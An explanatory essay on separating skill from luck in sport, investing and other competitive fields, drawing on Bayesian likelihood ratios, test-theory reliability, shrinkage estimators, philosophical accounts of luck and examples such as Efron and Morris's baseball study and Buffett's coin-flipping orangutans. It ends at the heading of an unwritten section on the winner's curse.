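# Is an exceptional career evidence of skill? Separating ability from chance in competitive fields

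## What does it mean for success to be evidence of skill?

In sport, investing, business, science and the arts, a few people build far better records than their rivals, and observers usually take such a record as a sign of unusual ability. But chance also produces extraordinary records, and it produces more of them when more people compete. Statisticians, psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied how to tell ability from chance. Much of the mathematics comes from the theory of mental tests, where the same problem arises because a pupil's mark depends both on what the pupil knows and on which questions happen to be on the test.

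An *outcome* is an observable result, such as a score, a return, a fortune or a citation count. *Skill* is the part of a person's results that would tend to recur if that person repeated the same kind of task. It includes every lasting trait, so a basketball player's height counts as skill along with a practised jump shot. *Luck*, or chance, is the part of a result that does not come from skill and that we would not expect to recur.

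Someone who asks whether a champion is "really that good" may mean any of three questions. Does the success make it more probable that the champion is skilled? How much of the success came from skill? Will the champion succeed again? People confuse these questions without noticing, though the answers can be very different. A chess grandmaster who beats a beginner wins almost entirely through skill, but the win is poor evidence that she is a grandmaster, because any decent club player would have won too. A sprinter can win a race on ability alone and then tear a tendon that keeps him from winning again. And someone with little skill can succeed repeatedly if the first success brought money or attention that made the second easy.

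### Evidence, strong and weak

A result is evidence of skill if it is more probable for a skilled person than for an unskilled one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the general rule that data support a hypothesis exactly when they are more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable they are, by dividing their probability if the hypothesis is true by their probability if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the data have no bearing on the hypothesis.

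To use the likelihood ratio, one needs a *prior*, the probability one gives to a claim before considering the evidence. The *posterior* is the probability one gives it afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that one fund manager in ten is skilled at picking shares, and that skilled managers beat the market in 60% of years while the others beat it in 50%. (The figures are invented.) Of 1,000 managers, 100 are skilled and 60 of those win in a given year, along with 450 of the 900 others, so 60 of the 510 winners are skilled. A winning year therefore raises the probability that a manager is skilled from 10% to just under 12%. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, and multiplying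 the prior odds of 1 to 9 by it gives posterior odds of 1.2 to 9. The winning year is evidence of skill, but it is very weak evidence, and almost nine winners in ten are unskilled.

Even strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. Titelbaum (2024) describes a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. A doctor who began at 50% should end at 90%, but one who began at 1 in 1,000 should still end below 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how much a new fact raises a claim's probability, from total evidence, which is how probable the claim is afterwards. People often confuse the two when they praise someone successful. The claim "She is one of the ten best investors alive" has a tiny prior probability because it is true of so few people, so a record that multiplies its odds by nine, or even ninety, may still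 leave it improbable.

A success is not evidence of skill just because it was improbable. Winning a lottery jackpot is far less likely than having a good year in the stock market, but skill does not improve anyone's chance of winning a fair lottery. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the jackpot is no evidence that the winner is skilled.

### Outcome = skill + luck

The example sorted managers into skilled and unskilled, but skill comes in degrees. In the usual model, skill is a quantity and each result is a sum: outcome = skill + luck. *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* (Connerly, 2024) applies this equation to sports and video games. The equation comes from *The Success Equation* by Michael Mauboussin, who took it from test theory, where it is written as observed score = true score + error.

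Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, sets out a version and states every assumption. Among people with the same true score, observed scores average out to that true score, and they vary by the same amount whether the true score is high or low. If the true score is skill and the deviation from it is luck, then skill and luck are independent in the sense that luck averages zero at every level of skill, and knowing how good someone is doesn't help predict whether their luck will be good or bad.

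Both quantities follow a *normal distribution* in this model, the bell-shaped curve on which most values lie near the average and extreme ones are rare. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. The standard deviation is the square root of the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean and the standard measure of how widely a group's results spread. Variance is useful here because, when skill and luck are independent, their variances simply add up to the variance of the outcomes. That makes it possible to ask what share of the spread in a group comes from differences in skill. The share is called *reliability*:

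$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of skill}}{\text{variance of skill} + \text{variance of luck}}$$

It runs from 0, where the differences between people's results are all luck, to 1, where they are all skill.

Suppose that in an amateur golf league, the players' skill has a standard deviation of 3 strokes a round and luck has one of 4. The variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the reliability is 9/25, or 0.36. Nobody can observe the spread of skill or luck directly, but the league can play a second round under the same conditions. Each player's skill stays the same, and luck in one round is unrelated to luck in the next, so anything the two sets of scores have in common must come from skill. Lewis shows that the correlation between two such rounds equals the reliability. A researcher can therefore measure the share of luck in a field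 without observing skill directly, as long as the same people try the same thing twice.

Reliability depends on the group being measured. Lewis warns against applying a figure from one population to another whose scores are more or less spread out. If the golf league expels everyone but its best players, so that the standard deviation of skill falls from 3 strokes to 1 while that of luck stays at 4, reliability drops from 0.36 to 1/17, or about 0.06. The game is the same and the remaining players are better than the old average, but the differences between their scores now come almost entirely from luck. Any claim that someone is skilled therefore needs a *reference class*, the group the person is compared with. Because reliability describes a group, a value of 0.36 does not mean that 36% of a particular golfer's round came from skill.

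Lewis grants that the model's assumptions hold only for simulated data, but argues that its formulas remain useful when the assumptions fail. That seems reasonable for golf scores. But the normal distribution fits fortunes and citation counts badly, because they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve allows.

### What philosophers mean by luck

In the model, luck is whatever remains after subtracting skill. Philosophers have tried to say directly what makes an event lucky, and a tennis match from 1988 is a good test of their answers.

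On 5 December 1988, Boris Becker, then 21, played Ivan Lendl, a five-time winner of the event, in the final of the season-ending Masters in New York. Each man had won 157 points and 27 games when the fifth set reached a tiebreak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Nearly 5 Hours, Becker Beats Lendl on Stroke of Luck*. Becker had a match point at 6–5, and on the 37th stroke of the rally he hit a low backhand from deep in the right-hand corner. The ball struck the top of the net and dropped over, which won him the match. Lendl said, "If you don't call this unlucky, you don't call anything unlucky."

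On the simplest account, a lucky event is one that was improbable just before it happened. Most versions add that it must matter to somebody. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose formula appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck*, measured luck as the importance of the event times the probability that it would not occur. Becker's shot counts as lucky by this measure, because balls seldom hit the tape and fall dead on the far side, and this one decided a title. The same bounce in the opening game would have mattered little. But the account has trouble with Becker's *victory*, which was not improbable. He was serving at match point against an opponent who had been exactly level with him, and it was not surprising that the tape should decide some point in a match of more than 300. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more extreme example of the same problem, in which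 billions of assassins pursue a superb fighter. Each attempt will almost certainly fail, but one of them will very probably succeed by a fluke, and the victim is unlucky however probable that fluke was.

Some philosophers measure the probability by what the person concerned had reason to believe. *Against Epistemic Accounts of Luck* gives the counterexample of Roger, whose friends have secretly rigged a lottery in his favour. Roger has every reason to think his win was a one-in-a-million event, though chance had almost nothing to do with it. The tennis case also counts against this view, because Becker would have been just as lucky if a camera and a fast computer had told him where the ball would land while it was still in the air.

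Perhaps a result is lucky when the player lacks control over it. Becker could aim a backhand low over the net, but no player can steer a ball by the few millimetres that decide what it does after hitting the tape. Stairs (2013), answering a reader's question about luck in professional golf, takes this view and argues that attributing a low score to luck does not explain it. The score has a full physical explanation, and the word "luck" only signals that this explanation does not lie mainly in things the players control. It is unclear, however, how much control a player needs for a result not to count as luck. The philosopher Steven Hales objects that even the best batter in baseball does not control whether he hits the ball, given the pitches, the fielders and the distractions, so a strict standard would count plainly skilful hits as luck. Defenders reply that Hales demands too much control.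 Both sides have a point, since all of Becker's strokes in the rally were lucky on the strict standard, but perhaps not even the last was on a loose one. Lack of control also may not be enough to make something lucky, since nobody controls sunrises and nobody calls them lucky.

The *modal* account defines luck by how easily an event could have failed to happen, rather than by lack of control. Pritchard (2015) restates and defends it. An event is lucky if it fails to occur in some "close possible worlds", situations that differ from the real one only in small ways and share the relevant starting conditions. Becker's shot counts as lucky because the ball would have fallen back on his own side had it flown slightly lower, which seems to be the right reason.

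*On luck and modality* criticizes the ways of making this precise. One version grades luck by the distance to the nearest world in which the outcome is different. But a lottery loser would have won a fortune if a few balls had landed differently, and so would count as very unlucky, even though nearly everyone loses. Another version grades luck by the proportion of close worlds in which the event fails to happen, but the result depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed every detail of Becker's swing and the air in the hall, the ball drops over every time. If we hold fixed only that Lendl had pinned him in the corner, the ball sometimes clears the net cleanly, sometimes hits the bottom of it, and occasionally clips the tape. The account does not settle which comparison is right. Also, in the nearest world where the ball falls back, Becker has not lost, because the score is 6–6 and the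 tiebreak continues.

Other philosophers combine lack of control with improbability or with the modal condition, and some recent work defines luck in terms of skill, by separating events that are based on skill from events that are not. Athletic achievement is one of the hard cases for such a view. Applied to Becker, it would assign the long rally to skill and the drop off the tape to luck, roughly as a tennis fan would. Hunt (2024), in *Luck, fate, and fortune*, has a related idea. Each person has a range of goals that they can reliably achieve. Good luck is outside help in reaching a goal beyond that range, like a gust that carries a discus farther than the thrower ever could, and bad luck is outside obstruction of a goal within it. Lendl had bad luck in this sense, because he could reliably return an ordinary backhand from that corner and the net denied him the chance.

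### Luck as the part that does not recur

All these accounts imply that the shot was lucky, more or less. They are much less clear about the title, which is what people have in mind when they ask how good Becker was.

The philosopher Rachel McKinnon's proposal, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the expected outcome view, is the closest to the statistician's notion of luck. It applies to series of events. Suppose a basketball player who can be expected to make 90% of her free throws makes 95 out of 100 one month. McKinnon holds that five of them were luck and that there is no way to find out which five. The statistical model likewise treats luck as the gap between a person's result and the average their results would approach over many repetitions. Every result therefore contains some luck, usually a little, and it is bad as often as it is good.

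This definition of luck differs from the philosophers' definitions in two ways that matter for reading a record. First, luck doesn't depend on importance, so a net cord in the first game counts as much as one on match point if each decides one point. Second, it doesn't depend on control. A player who hits the ball unusually well one evening, entirely through his own effort, and never plays that well again was lucky that evening by this definition. An advantage that recurs is skill even if the person who has it neither earned it nor understands it. This includes inborn talent, which Rescher regarded as good fortune rather than luck.

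The statistical definition also makes it possible to test some vague claims about luck by counting. The Los Angeles Times reported that Becker had said several times that week that net cords were the mark of No. 1 players. He had lost points to them at least half a dozen times in his five matches. *Becker Serves a Deutsch Treat*, also in the Los Angeles Times, recalled that another net cord saved him the following summer, when he was a point from defeat against Derrick Rostagno in the second round of the US Open, and that he went on to win the tournament. Two such escapes in under a year might suggest a skill. To test that, someone would have to record many players' net cords over two seasons, including the forgotten ones in dull sets, and check whether the players who gained most from them in the first season also gained most in the second. If they did, clipping the net would be a skill.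 If the correlation were near zero, it would be luck, even for champions.

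## How much should a success change our estimate of someone's skill?

Two records can look identical but differ greatly as evidence of skill. Suppose that in some field one competitor in 100 is skilled, and unskilled competitors win half the time. To calculate the probability that someone who has just won ten times in a row is skilled, we also need to know how often skilled competitors win.

### Ten wins in a row

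Suppose skilled competitors win 60% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. A good investor might have a 60% success rate if a win means beating the market over a year. The probability of winning ten in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.006, for a skilled competitor and $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, for an unskilled one. The likelihood ratio is therefore $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. Ten straight wins would change the odds that a competitor is skilled from 1 to 99 to 6.2 to 99, which is a probability of just under 6%.

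A dominant tennis player might win 90% of her matches. If skill has that much effect, the likelihood ratio is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. The posterior odds are then 357 to 99, a probability of about 78%. The difference is easier to see among 100,000 competitors, of whom 1,000 are skilled.

| How often the skilled win | Skilled competitors with ten straight wins | Unskilled competitors with ten straight wins | Share of the streaks that belong to skilled people |
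|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 97 | 6% |
| 90% | 349 | 97 | 78% |

Unskilled investors produce 97 perfect records either way, and a larger group of them would produce more. Ten straight wins are weak evidence of an investor's skill, largely because skilled investors hardly ever win ten in a row either.

People sometimes defend a career by comparing it with an athlete's record. The comparison is fair if skill has a similar effect on each trial and the two records contain a similar number of independent trials. An investor's ten good years are weaker evidence of skill than a tennis player's ten straight wins, because skill affects a year's return less than it affects a tennis match. A founder's record may also be weaker evidence, because it is short. Even if skill raised the chance of building a successful company from 50% to 90%, two successes out of two would give a likelihood ratio of only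 3.2 and a probability of skill of about 3%.

Trials are independent if, for a person of given skill, the result of one doesn't change the chance of success in the next. Ten winning years that all come from holding the same company's shares may reflect only one good decision. If skilled people make good decisions 60% of the time and others 50%, one good decision raises the probability that someone is skilled from 1% to 1.2%.

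When skill has only a small effect on each result, it takes a great many trials to provide strong evidence of it. For an investor, each winning year multiplies the odds of being skilled by 1.2 and each losing year multiplies them by 0.8, so at a 60% success rate the losses cancel most of what the wins add. At that rate, it typically takes about 290 independent trials to match the evidence in the tennis player's ten straight wins, compared with about 16 for a tennis player who wins 90% of the time. A trader who places hundreds of separate bets a year could therefore build a convincing record fairly quickly, but an investor with one result a year could not do it in a lifetime.

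### Skill as a matter of degree

Few fields divide into the skilled and the unskilled, so it is more useful to ask how skilled someone probably is. In the amateur golf league from the previous section, the standard deviation is 3 strokes a round for skill and 4 for luck, so the reliability is 0.36. Suppose a player beats the league average by 10 strokes in one round. How much better than average is she, probably?

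She might owe all 10 strokes to skill, but a golfer that good is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the league has hardly any. Or she might be an average golfer who had 10 strokes of luck, which is also rare. Under the normal model, the most probable split is 3.6 strokes of skill and 6.4 of luck, which is about three times as probable as all luck and about 35 times as probable as all skill.

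The general rule follows from outcome = skill + luck. When luck is independent of skill, the only thing that skill and outcome share is skill itself, so their covariance (the measure of how far two quantities vary together) equals the variance of skill. The best straight-line prediction of skill from the outcome has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the outcome. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* goes through the algebra. The slope is the variance of skill over the variance of outcomes, which is exactly the reliability:

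$$\text{estimated skill} = \text{group mean} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{result} - \text{group mean})$$

This is Kelley's formula, named after the American statistician Truman Kelley. Moving an estimate from the observed result towards the group mean is called *shrinkage*. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that with a reliability of 0 everyone gets the same estimate, the group mean, and with a reliability of 1 everyone keeps their own score. In a field with a reliability of 0.9, the golfer's 10 strokes would count as 9. In the league that had expelled all but its best players, where reliability was about 0.06, they would count as 0.6.

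Our estimate of the golfer's skill is 3.6 strokes, with a posterior standard deviation of 2.4, so there is still about a 7% chance that she is below the league average. But taking her score at face value would give a larger typical error of 4 strokes.

If she plays again, we should expect her to beat the average by 3.6 strokes, because she will still have her skill but probably not her luck. She has only about one chance in twelve of beating it by 10 or more again. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people picked for extreme results to be less extreme the next time. It happens even if the player doesn't become complacent or lose her nerve. It also works backwards in time, since the players with the best second rounds will on average have been less impressive in the first. The league as a whole doesn't become more equal, because other players get lucky and take the extreme places.

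### Galton and the pellets

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist, discovered the effect while studying heredity. He measured the heights of hundreds of people and found that the children of unusually tall parents were taller than average, but less so than their parents. In his 1886 paper, he estimated that the children's heights differed from the average by about two-thirds as much as their parents' did, so parents who were each two inches above the average for their sex could expect children about one and a third inches above it. The statistical pattern was real, but he wrongly attributed it to children inheriting partly from more distant ancestors, who would be closer to average.

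Galton also had a mechanical model, a board on which pellets fall through rows of pins and pile up in a bell curve. He imagined letting the pile fall through a second set of pins and asked where the pellets in one of the outer compartments had come from. More had come from nearer the middle than from directly above, because the middle held far more pellets that could drift outwards. Similarly, most outstanding scores come from moderately good players who had a good day, because moderately good players far outnumber superb ones.

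Even professional statisticians have overlooked regression to the mean. In 1933 Horace Secrist published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, a large collection of data in which the most profitable firms drifted towards the average in later years and the least profitable ones improved. He concluded that competition was making firms alike, but the spread of profit rates had hardly changed, so the pattern was only regression. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found flight instructors making the same mistake. One told him that cadets usually did worse after praise and better after a scolding. Instructors praise unusually good manoeuvres and scold unusually bad ones, so the next attempt will tend to be more ordinary whatever they say.

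### What more trials add

A longer record deserves less shrinkage. Over several independent trials good and bad luck partly cancel, and *Regression to the mean*, a text on sports statistics, gives the rule: if luck has variance $\sigma^2$ in one trial, it has variance $\sigma^2/n$ in the average of $n$ trials. The variance of skill stays the same, so

$$\text{reliability after } n \text{ trials} = \frac{n}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{variance of luck in one trial}}{\text{variance of skill}}$$

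The number $k$ is the number of observations at which reliability reaches one half, as *Regression with Changing Talent Levels*, from the baseball statistics site FanGraphs, explains. It is 16/9, or just under two rounds, for the full golf league and 16 rounds for the league of only the best players. The table shows how much to credit a player whose rounds average 5 strokes better than the rest of her league.

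| Rounds played | Reliability, full league | Estimated skill, full league | Reliability, best players only | Estimated skill, best players only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.8 strokes | 0.06 | 0.3 strokes |
| 4 | 0.69 | 3.5 strokes | 0.20 | 1.0 stroke |
| 16 | 0.90 | 4.5 strokes | 0.50 | 2.5 strokes |
| 64 | 0.97 | 4.9 strokes | 0.80 | 4.0 strokes |

A record that is enough to judge a player's skill among amateurs can be too little to judge it among professionals. We learn about as much about skill from sixteen rounds among the best players as from two rounds in the full league.

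All this assumes that the luck in each trial is independent of the luck in the others. If a player's four rounds are all on a course that happens to suit her, her scores share much of the same luck, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition of a measurement. A researcher who wants to know how exam candidates would rank on another day, but computes reliability from a single sitting, leaves out the variation between days and will probably get too high a figure. Likewise, an investor's monthly results within one long boom may look very reliable, but someone who wants to know how well the investor does in general also needs results from other kinds of market.

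### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on a case where they could check the answers. They used the first 45 official turns at bat of 18 major-league baseball players in the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average, the share of those turns that end in a hit, for the rest of the season. They wanted one unusually good hitter in the sample because they expected an extreme player to be hard for the method, so they began with Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, who had batted 45 times by 26 April. The other 17 were all the players the New York Times listed with 45 turns at bat that week or the next.

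The early averages ran from .156 to .400, with a mean of .265. Over 45 turns at bat, chance alone gives a .265 hitter's average a standard deviation of about .066, so he could easily hit .200 or .330 with no change in skill. Efron and Morris used the spread of the 18 averages to estimate that a player's own average should get a weight of only 0.209, with the other 0.791 going to the group mean. The 0.209 corresponds to reliability in Kelley's formula. This weighting lowered Clemente's .400 to .290 and raised Thurman Munson's .178 to .244.

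Efron and Morris then compared the predictions with the players' averages over the rest of the season. The three best early hitters fell from an average of .378 to .307, and the three worst rose from .178 to .267. Efron and Morris measured the errors on a rescaled version of the averages, which makes the amount of luck nearly equal for all players. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. The shrunken averages were closer for 15 of the 18 players.

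That is a large gain from a crude method, though the sample was only 18 players in one season, and Efron and Morris called the problem contrived. The method assumes that each player has a fixed chance of getting a hit. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* used the records of every major-league player in 2005 and found this assumption reasonably accurate over a month or longer.

Clemente's hits should raise the forecast for Munson, even though Munson played for another team in another league. The other players show what a major-league hitter's average usually looks like, and 45 turns at bat are too few to establish one man's own average. The statistician Charles Stein had shown in the 1950s that a similar result holds more generally. When one estimates three or more quantities from measurements with normally distributed errors of equal variance, a suitable shrinkage rule has a lower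 expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. (If the rule shrinks towards the group's own average, it needs at least four quantities.)

But the guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each person, and the person whose estimate gets worse is often the exceptional one. Clemente hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate of .290 was too low by about as much as his early average had been too high. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation in which nine of ten true values were fairly close together and the tenth was far above them. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage improved the estimates of the nine but almost doubled the average squared error for the tenth. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move from the player's own result. One limit put Clemente at .334 and reduced the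 total error a little further. A stricter limit put him at .351 but made the total error larger than it was with ordinary shrinkage.

Baseball followers knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, so the other 17 players were a poor guide to him. If Efron and Morris had shrunk his average towards that of established stars, they would have got a higher estimate from the same 45 turns at bat. Brennan objects more generally that, in theory, a person has as many different estimates as there are groups they belong to. An investor with one good year is also a graduate of some university, an employee of some firm and a member of some age group, and each group has its own mean and spread of skill.

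I think the objection shows that Kelley's formula is incomplete, since it doesn't specify which group to use, but not that we should go back to raw scores. Using a raw score means assuming a reliability of 1, which is usually less accurate than shrinking towards the average of any sensible group. A better response is to use relevant facts, such as age and experience, to predict a person's score, then shrink the actual score towards that prediction. Two people with identical results can still get different estimates because they come from different groups, which is a good reason to award a golf trophy for the lowest score and keep shrinkage for forecasting who will play well next month.

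### How strong can evidence of skill be?

Much of the above favours caution, but Mark Xu argues in a short essay, *Strong Evidence Is Common*, that people can also be too cautious. If a stranger asks his name and he says "Mark Xu", the stranger will probably believe him and might bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says the same. The odds that he had that name were perhaps one to a million before he spoke, so his answer had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million to one. Xu applies the same reasoning to trading. If only the top 1% of traders can make a profit, he says, a person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being one of them, and that might be easy to get.

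Even less evidence is needed than Xu suggests. With prior odds of 1 to 99, a likelihood ratio of 99 is enough to bring the probability of skill to 50%, and a ratio of 200 would bring it to about 67%. How easily a trader can get such evidence depends on how much skill improves the chance of winning. If skill raises it from 50% to 90%, ten straight wins are enough. If skill raises it only to 60%, it takes 26 straight wins to reach a ratio of 99. Xu's essay doesn't specify what record would be enough, so his claim that the evidence might be easy to get depends on facts about trading that he leaves open.

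His example of the name works because people rarely lie about their names. In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the essay, someone answers "no" when asked whether he is evil. An evil person would very likely say "no" too, so the likelihood ratio is less than 2. A fund manager's claim to be skilled is more like this answer than like a stranger's name, since managers who have merely been lucky will make the same claim just as sincerely.

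Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied to Xu that people become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence and neglecting the correlations between them. Markets stay in one regime for long periods, Beri argued, so a strategy that does very well for a year may do no better than average in the next. A trader who made 250 profitable trades in that year might count 250 successes when her only success was choosing a strategy that suited the market. This seems to me the most serious problem for Xu's trading example, because it applies even to a trader who is honest and careful with figures.

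Another difficulty, raised by Marcello Herreshoff, is that some kinds of evidence limit how certain we can be. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, then inspecting a stranger's licence, however thoroughly, can't make us more than 99.9% sure of their name. Herreshoff thinks strong evidence makes an improbable idea worth considering much more often than it makes a plausible idea nearly certain.

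*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how low such a ceiling on confidence can be. In its model of police line-ups, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and then witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the police start out 50% sure of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make them 95% sure. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt less probable, because unanimity is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one.

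The same reasoning applies to the tennis player with ten straight wins. Suppose that one player in 100, skilled or not, has a hidden advantage that lets anyone win 90% of the time, such as a run of very weak opponents. (This figure is also invented.) The likelihood ratio for ten wins falls from 357 to about 78, and the probability that she is skilled falls from 78% to 44%. Ten more wins would add little, because the ratio can't exceed 100 however long the streak, which limits the probability of skill to about 50%. Raising it further would take results that weak opponents couldn't explain, such as a few wins against highly ranked players.

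## Does it matter that the winner was picked out of thousands?

The physicist Enrico Fermi, while working on the atomic bomb, is said to have asked General Leslie Groves, the project's director, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in every hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that the opposing forces were about equal in most theatres of the war, so a general had a one in two chance of winning a battle and a one in 32 chance of winning five in a row. That is about 3%, so chance alone would produce about as many great generals as Groves had counted.

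The conversation may never have happened. Hunter, in *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, quotes it from a book by the management theorist W. Edwards Deming, who credited it to the military historian John Keegan. The quoted version begins "there is a story". Contributors to *"Great generals" and mathematics*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, reported that it appears neither in the memoir by Fermi's wife nor in a recent biography of Groves. They also found that the astronomer Carl Sagan had told a version without Groves, which he said he had heard at Chicago, where he was a student in the 1950s. Physicists probably passed the story on by word of mouth.

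The arithmetic is correct if each general fights exactly five battles. A general who fights ten has about an 11% chance of winning five in a row at some point, even if every battle is a coin toss. The match with Groves's 3% also doesn't show that generals are equally good. If one general in 100 won 60% of his battles and the others won 50%, about 3.2% would win their first five, and Groves's estimate is too rough to distinguish that from the 3.1% expected by chance. If half of them won 70% and the other half 30%, the figure would be about 8.5%, well above his estimate.

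Deutsch and Madow (1961), in *A note on the appearance of wisdom in large bureaucratic organizations*, raised the same problem for officials. They asked whether a large organisation might, by chance alone, contain at least one man who had made all the right decisions but was no more competent than his less successful colleagues. They called such a man "pseudowise". If 1,000 officials each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. His employer will probably promote him, and his rank will then look like further evidence of his judgement, though it results from the same ten tosses.

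### One winner among 10,000

As long as we know how common skill is, the probability that a particular winner is skilled is no lower because they were the best of a large crowd, even though both examples suggest that their record means less.

For an investor from the previous section judged alone, ten straight wins raised the probability of skill from 1% to just under 6%. If we instead start with 10,000 such investors and pick out those who won ten times in a row, we get on average 9.7 of the 9,900 unskilled investors and 0.6 of the 100 skilled ones, so the skilled share is again just under 6%. The share would be the same among a million investors, because a larger field adds skilled and unskilled winners in the same proportion.

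The crowd seems important because it exposes a common mistake. An unskilled investor has one chance in 1,024 of winning ten times in a row, and people easily conclude that a perfect record has only one chance in 1,024 of being luck. Hearing that 10,000 people were trying corrects this, since about ten of them would have managed it by luck. But someone who started from a prior of 1% never made the mistake. If they now lower their estimate of the winner's skill because of the crowd, they are discounting the same record twice.

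The size of the field can matter indirectly, by changing the prior probability that a competitor is skilled. If 90,000 amateurs with no skill join the 10,000 investors, only one competitor in 1,000 is skilled. Someone with a perfect record then has about a 0.6% chance of being skilled, if we don't know which group they came from. If we know the winner was one of the original 10,000, we can ignore the newcomers.

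The calculation also assumes that each investor has only one record and discloses it whether it is good or bad. A firm might instead run 1,000 independent strategies for ten years and advertise only the best. It would then have a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect record if it were unskilled, and would be almost certain to find one if it were skilled. The likelihood ratio drops from 6.2 to 1.6, so the advertised record is very weak evidence of skill. The evidence is weaker because the firm chose among its own attempts and hid the rest. Choosing one investor from thousands who each disclose a single record would not weaken the evidence about that investor.

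This kind of reasoning does not discredit every successful person, as some people object that it would, because in some fields luck rarely produces success. There is no large body of failed neurosurgeons from which a few lucky ones could emerge, and even if there were, it would not produce many. Suppose that an untrained person could remove a brain tumour without killing the patient once in 1,000 attempts, and a trained surgeon 95 times in 100. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 950, and two have a ratio of about 900,000. If 10,000 impostors each tried two operations, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them succeeded at both. A surgeon also has to succeed at nearly every operation, while an investor can get rich from one holding despite being wrong most of the time.

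Neurosurgeons as a group are plainly skilled compared with the public, but when one neurosurgeon has a better record than others, the difference can still be luck. If 5% of an average surgeon's patients die after a certain operation, about 12% of average surgeons will lose two or fewer of their first 100 patients. A hospital system with 200 equally good surgeons would then have around 24 whose recorded death rate was less than half the usual rate.

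### Does anyone in the field have skill?

So far we have assumed that we know what share of competitors are skilled. Often we don't, and people point to a champion as proof that anyone in the field is skilled. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how they found the champion.

Imagine a new game in which either nobody has any skill, or one player in 100 is skilled and wins 90% of the time. Both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Before play begins, a friend names one player at random, and that player wins ten games in a row. The probability that the game involves skill rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability that this player is skilled is 64%.

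Now suppose that the friend names nobody in advance, but searches the records of 10,000 players afterwards and picks one of the perfect records at random. Pure chance would produce about ten perfect records among that many players, so the search was practically certain to succeed whether or not the game involves skill. The probability that it does therefore stays at 50%, and the probability that this player is skilled is only 39%. The player named in advance had the same record but a 64% probability of being skilled, entirely because that player's wins were also evidence that the game involves skill.

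The friend could make up for this by counting all the perfect records. There should be about 10 if the game is pure chance and about 45 if it is not, so the count would show which is true. Counting would not help in the investors' case, where skilled people win only 60% of the time. The expected count there is 9.8 if investing is pure chance and 10.3 if it is not, and luck moves the count by about three either way. Telling the two apart would require the players' full results, including the losses.

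The investor Warren Buffett tried to address this problem in a 1984 talk, *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*, published by Columbia Business School. He asked his audience to imagine 225 million Americans each betting a dollar on a coin toss. Every morning after that, the losers would drop out and the winners would stake everything on another toss. After ten days, about 220,000 people would have called every toss correctly and have a little over $1,000 each. After twenty days, 215 would remain, each with a little over $1 million. Buffett said they would write books about their methods and ask sceptical professors why there were 215 of them if it couldn't be done. A professor would eventually reply that 225 million orangutans would have produced much the same result.

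Buffett then asked what we would think if 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha. He said we would look for a cause at the zoo, such as what the keeper fed them. He argued that a disproportionate number of successful investors were likewise followers of one man, Benjamin Graham, who taught them to buy shares for less than the underlying business was worth. Buffett said he had identified the investors in his examples as superior beforehand, the most recent more than fifteen years earlier. If he had instead found them by searching thousands of records, he said, his audience should stop paying attention.

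Buffett also addressed imitation. If 100 people copy the calls of one persuasive coin-flipper who happens to win, they all win through the same piece of luck. The investors he cited followed a common theory, but he reported that their portfolios had very few stocks in common.

This is the right kind of argument, because a cluster of winners can be evidence of skill where a single winner is not. But its strength depends on how many orangutans the zoo had. Chance would give a zoo with 1% of the country's orangutans about two of the 215 winners, so 40 would be astonishing, but it would give a zoo with a fifth of them 43. Buffett did not say how many people had studied or followed Graham and done badly. His best evidence is the four junior employees at Graham's firm between 1954 and 1956, because he chose them by employer rather than by results. He could trace three of their records, and all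 three men went on to beat the market. However, Buffett was one of the three, and few people would have asked about the others if he had not become famous, so the group provides only two useful records, which are some evidence of skill but not much.

He learned of the other investors through friends and classes, and the claim that he picked them in advance rests largely on his own account. Their results may also be less independent than their holdings suggest. Two portfolios with no shares in common can both do well because cheap shares in general have done well for a few decades.

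### The winner's curse

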